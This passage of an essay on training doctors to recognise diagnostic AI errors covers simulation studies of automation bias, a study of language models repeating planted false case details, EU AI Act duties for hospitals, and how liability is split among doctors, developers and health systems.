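Physicians could also encounter wrong AI answers in a simulation before they encounter them on a ward. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a similar simulation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model, using 40 cases chosen to be hard. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation.

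Doctors included the right diagnosis among their three choices 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% of the time without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations.

That last figure alone would exaggerate the assistant's influence. The assistant also ran in the background of the other consultations, and doctors who couldn't see its wrong suggestion made the same diagnosis 38.8% of the time. The 17-point difference is the better estimate of over-reliance, and it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

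Cusacovich and colleagues designed their study to test the assistant, and the doctors had only a 30-minute introduction to the software. The same set-up could train doctors if they found out after each consultation where the assistant had gone wrong. Teachers could include patients the assistant was not designed for, such as children, and then test the doctors on a different group it was not designed for. Without that test, teachers couldn't tell whether doctors had learned to recognise mismatches in general or only the ones they had practised.

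*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes an American pilot in which second-year medical students attend a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then use a chatbot in a purpose-built web application. Starting this early could be useful, but second-year students have little medical knowledge to help them catch the chatbot's errors.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* argues that when a language model repeats or elaborates on a false detail in a case, its answer may sound too plausible for even a trained doctor to notice the error. It cites a study by Omar and colleagues, who put one false detail, such as an invented laboratory value, into each of 300 written cases. Six language models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 66% of their answers on average. Better prompts reduced this to 44%.

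That is possible, but Omar and colleagues tested models, not doctors. A doctor who has learned to check a model's answer against the patient's records would have a fair chance of noticing an invented laboratory value. The study suggests that teaching doctors to write prompts, as the Pakistani course did, would help modestly, but it also gives good reason not to rely on prompts alone.

### What European law asks of hospitals

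Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. The level required depends on the staff's existing knowledge and on where they will use the system.

Two further articles apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that covers most diagnostic AI sold as a medical device. Under Article 14, suppliers must design a system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and override its answers. Under Article 26, a hospital must give that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must follow the supplier's instructions. Where the hospital controls the input data, it must also make sure the data suit the system's intended purpose.

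The last duty is the most relevant to the infant's case. A hospital that sends children's X-rays to a program designed for adults would struggle to meet it, even if the doctor who received the result was well trained. But Articles 14 and 26 don't yet apply to medical devices, and an amending law in 2026 postponed them further.

The Act places these duties on organisations, not on individual doctors. The word "authority" in Article 26 is important because a doctor who recognises a mismatch gains little from the training if they can't overrule the program or have it switched off.

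### Who should carry the burden

Training can also make clinicians responsible for faults they cannot detect. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule with ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document and justify the decision, and they face liability if the tool turns out to be right.

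The World Health Organization and regulators in the United States and Europe recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. Toro-Tobon objects that this makes doctors, who are already short of time and attention, the final guarantors of systems they can't inspect. A course certificate could make their position worse, because after an error a hospital or manufacturer could argue that the doctor had learned about automation bias and should have known better.

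The objection is strongest when clinicians can't see the mismatch in any single patient, as with the one behind Michigan's sepsis alerts, and weaker when the mismatch is visible and the maker has disclosed it, as with the infant's age.

The American Medical Association divides the responsibility along similar lines. In a late 2026 brief, it assigns separate duties to physicians, developers and the organisations that install clinical AI (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The association argues that physicians shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when so much of a tool's development and installation is outside their control.

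The AMA has an obvious interest in limiting its members' liability, but it still gives physicians a role that requires some knowledge of the tools. Its position on the federal AI action plan is that clinical experts are uniquely qualified to judge whether a tool is valid for a given indication. Medical Economics reports that at an earlier panel on the subject, a speaker named Curtis told physicians that they are ultimately responsible for patients' outcomes and called for laws requiring developers to disclose what their tools can and can't do.

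Doctors need to know less when a diagnostic tool is better designed, but they still have to understand its warnings and recognize unsuitable inputs that its rules and detectors miss. A general chatbot accepts whatever a doctor types, so the doctor has to judge whether the question is suitable for it.

The necessary knowledge can still fit on a short card. For Lunit's program, the card could say that the program receives the film but not the patient's history, that its developers trained it on adults, that it can report only ten findings, and whom to call if its results change. A doctor could read the card in less than a minute and would need only a basic AI literacy course to understand it. The maker has to supply the facts, and the hospital has to put them where the doctor will see them and give her time to learn them. If neither has done so, it is hard to see why the doctor should be held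 responsible for the 88%.
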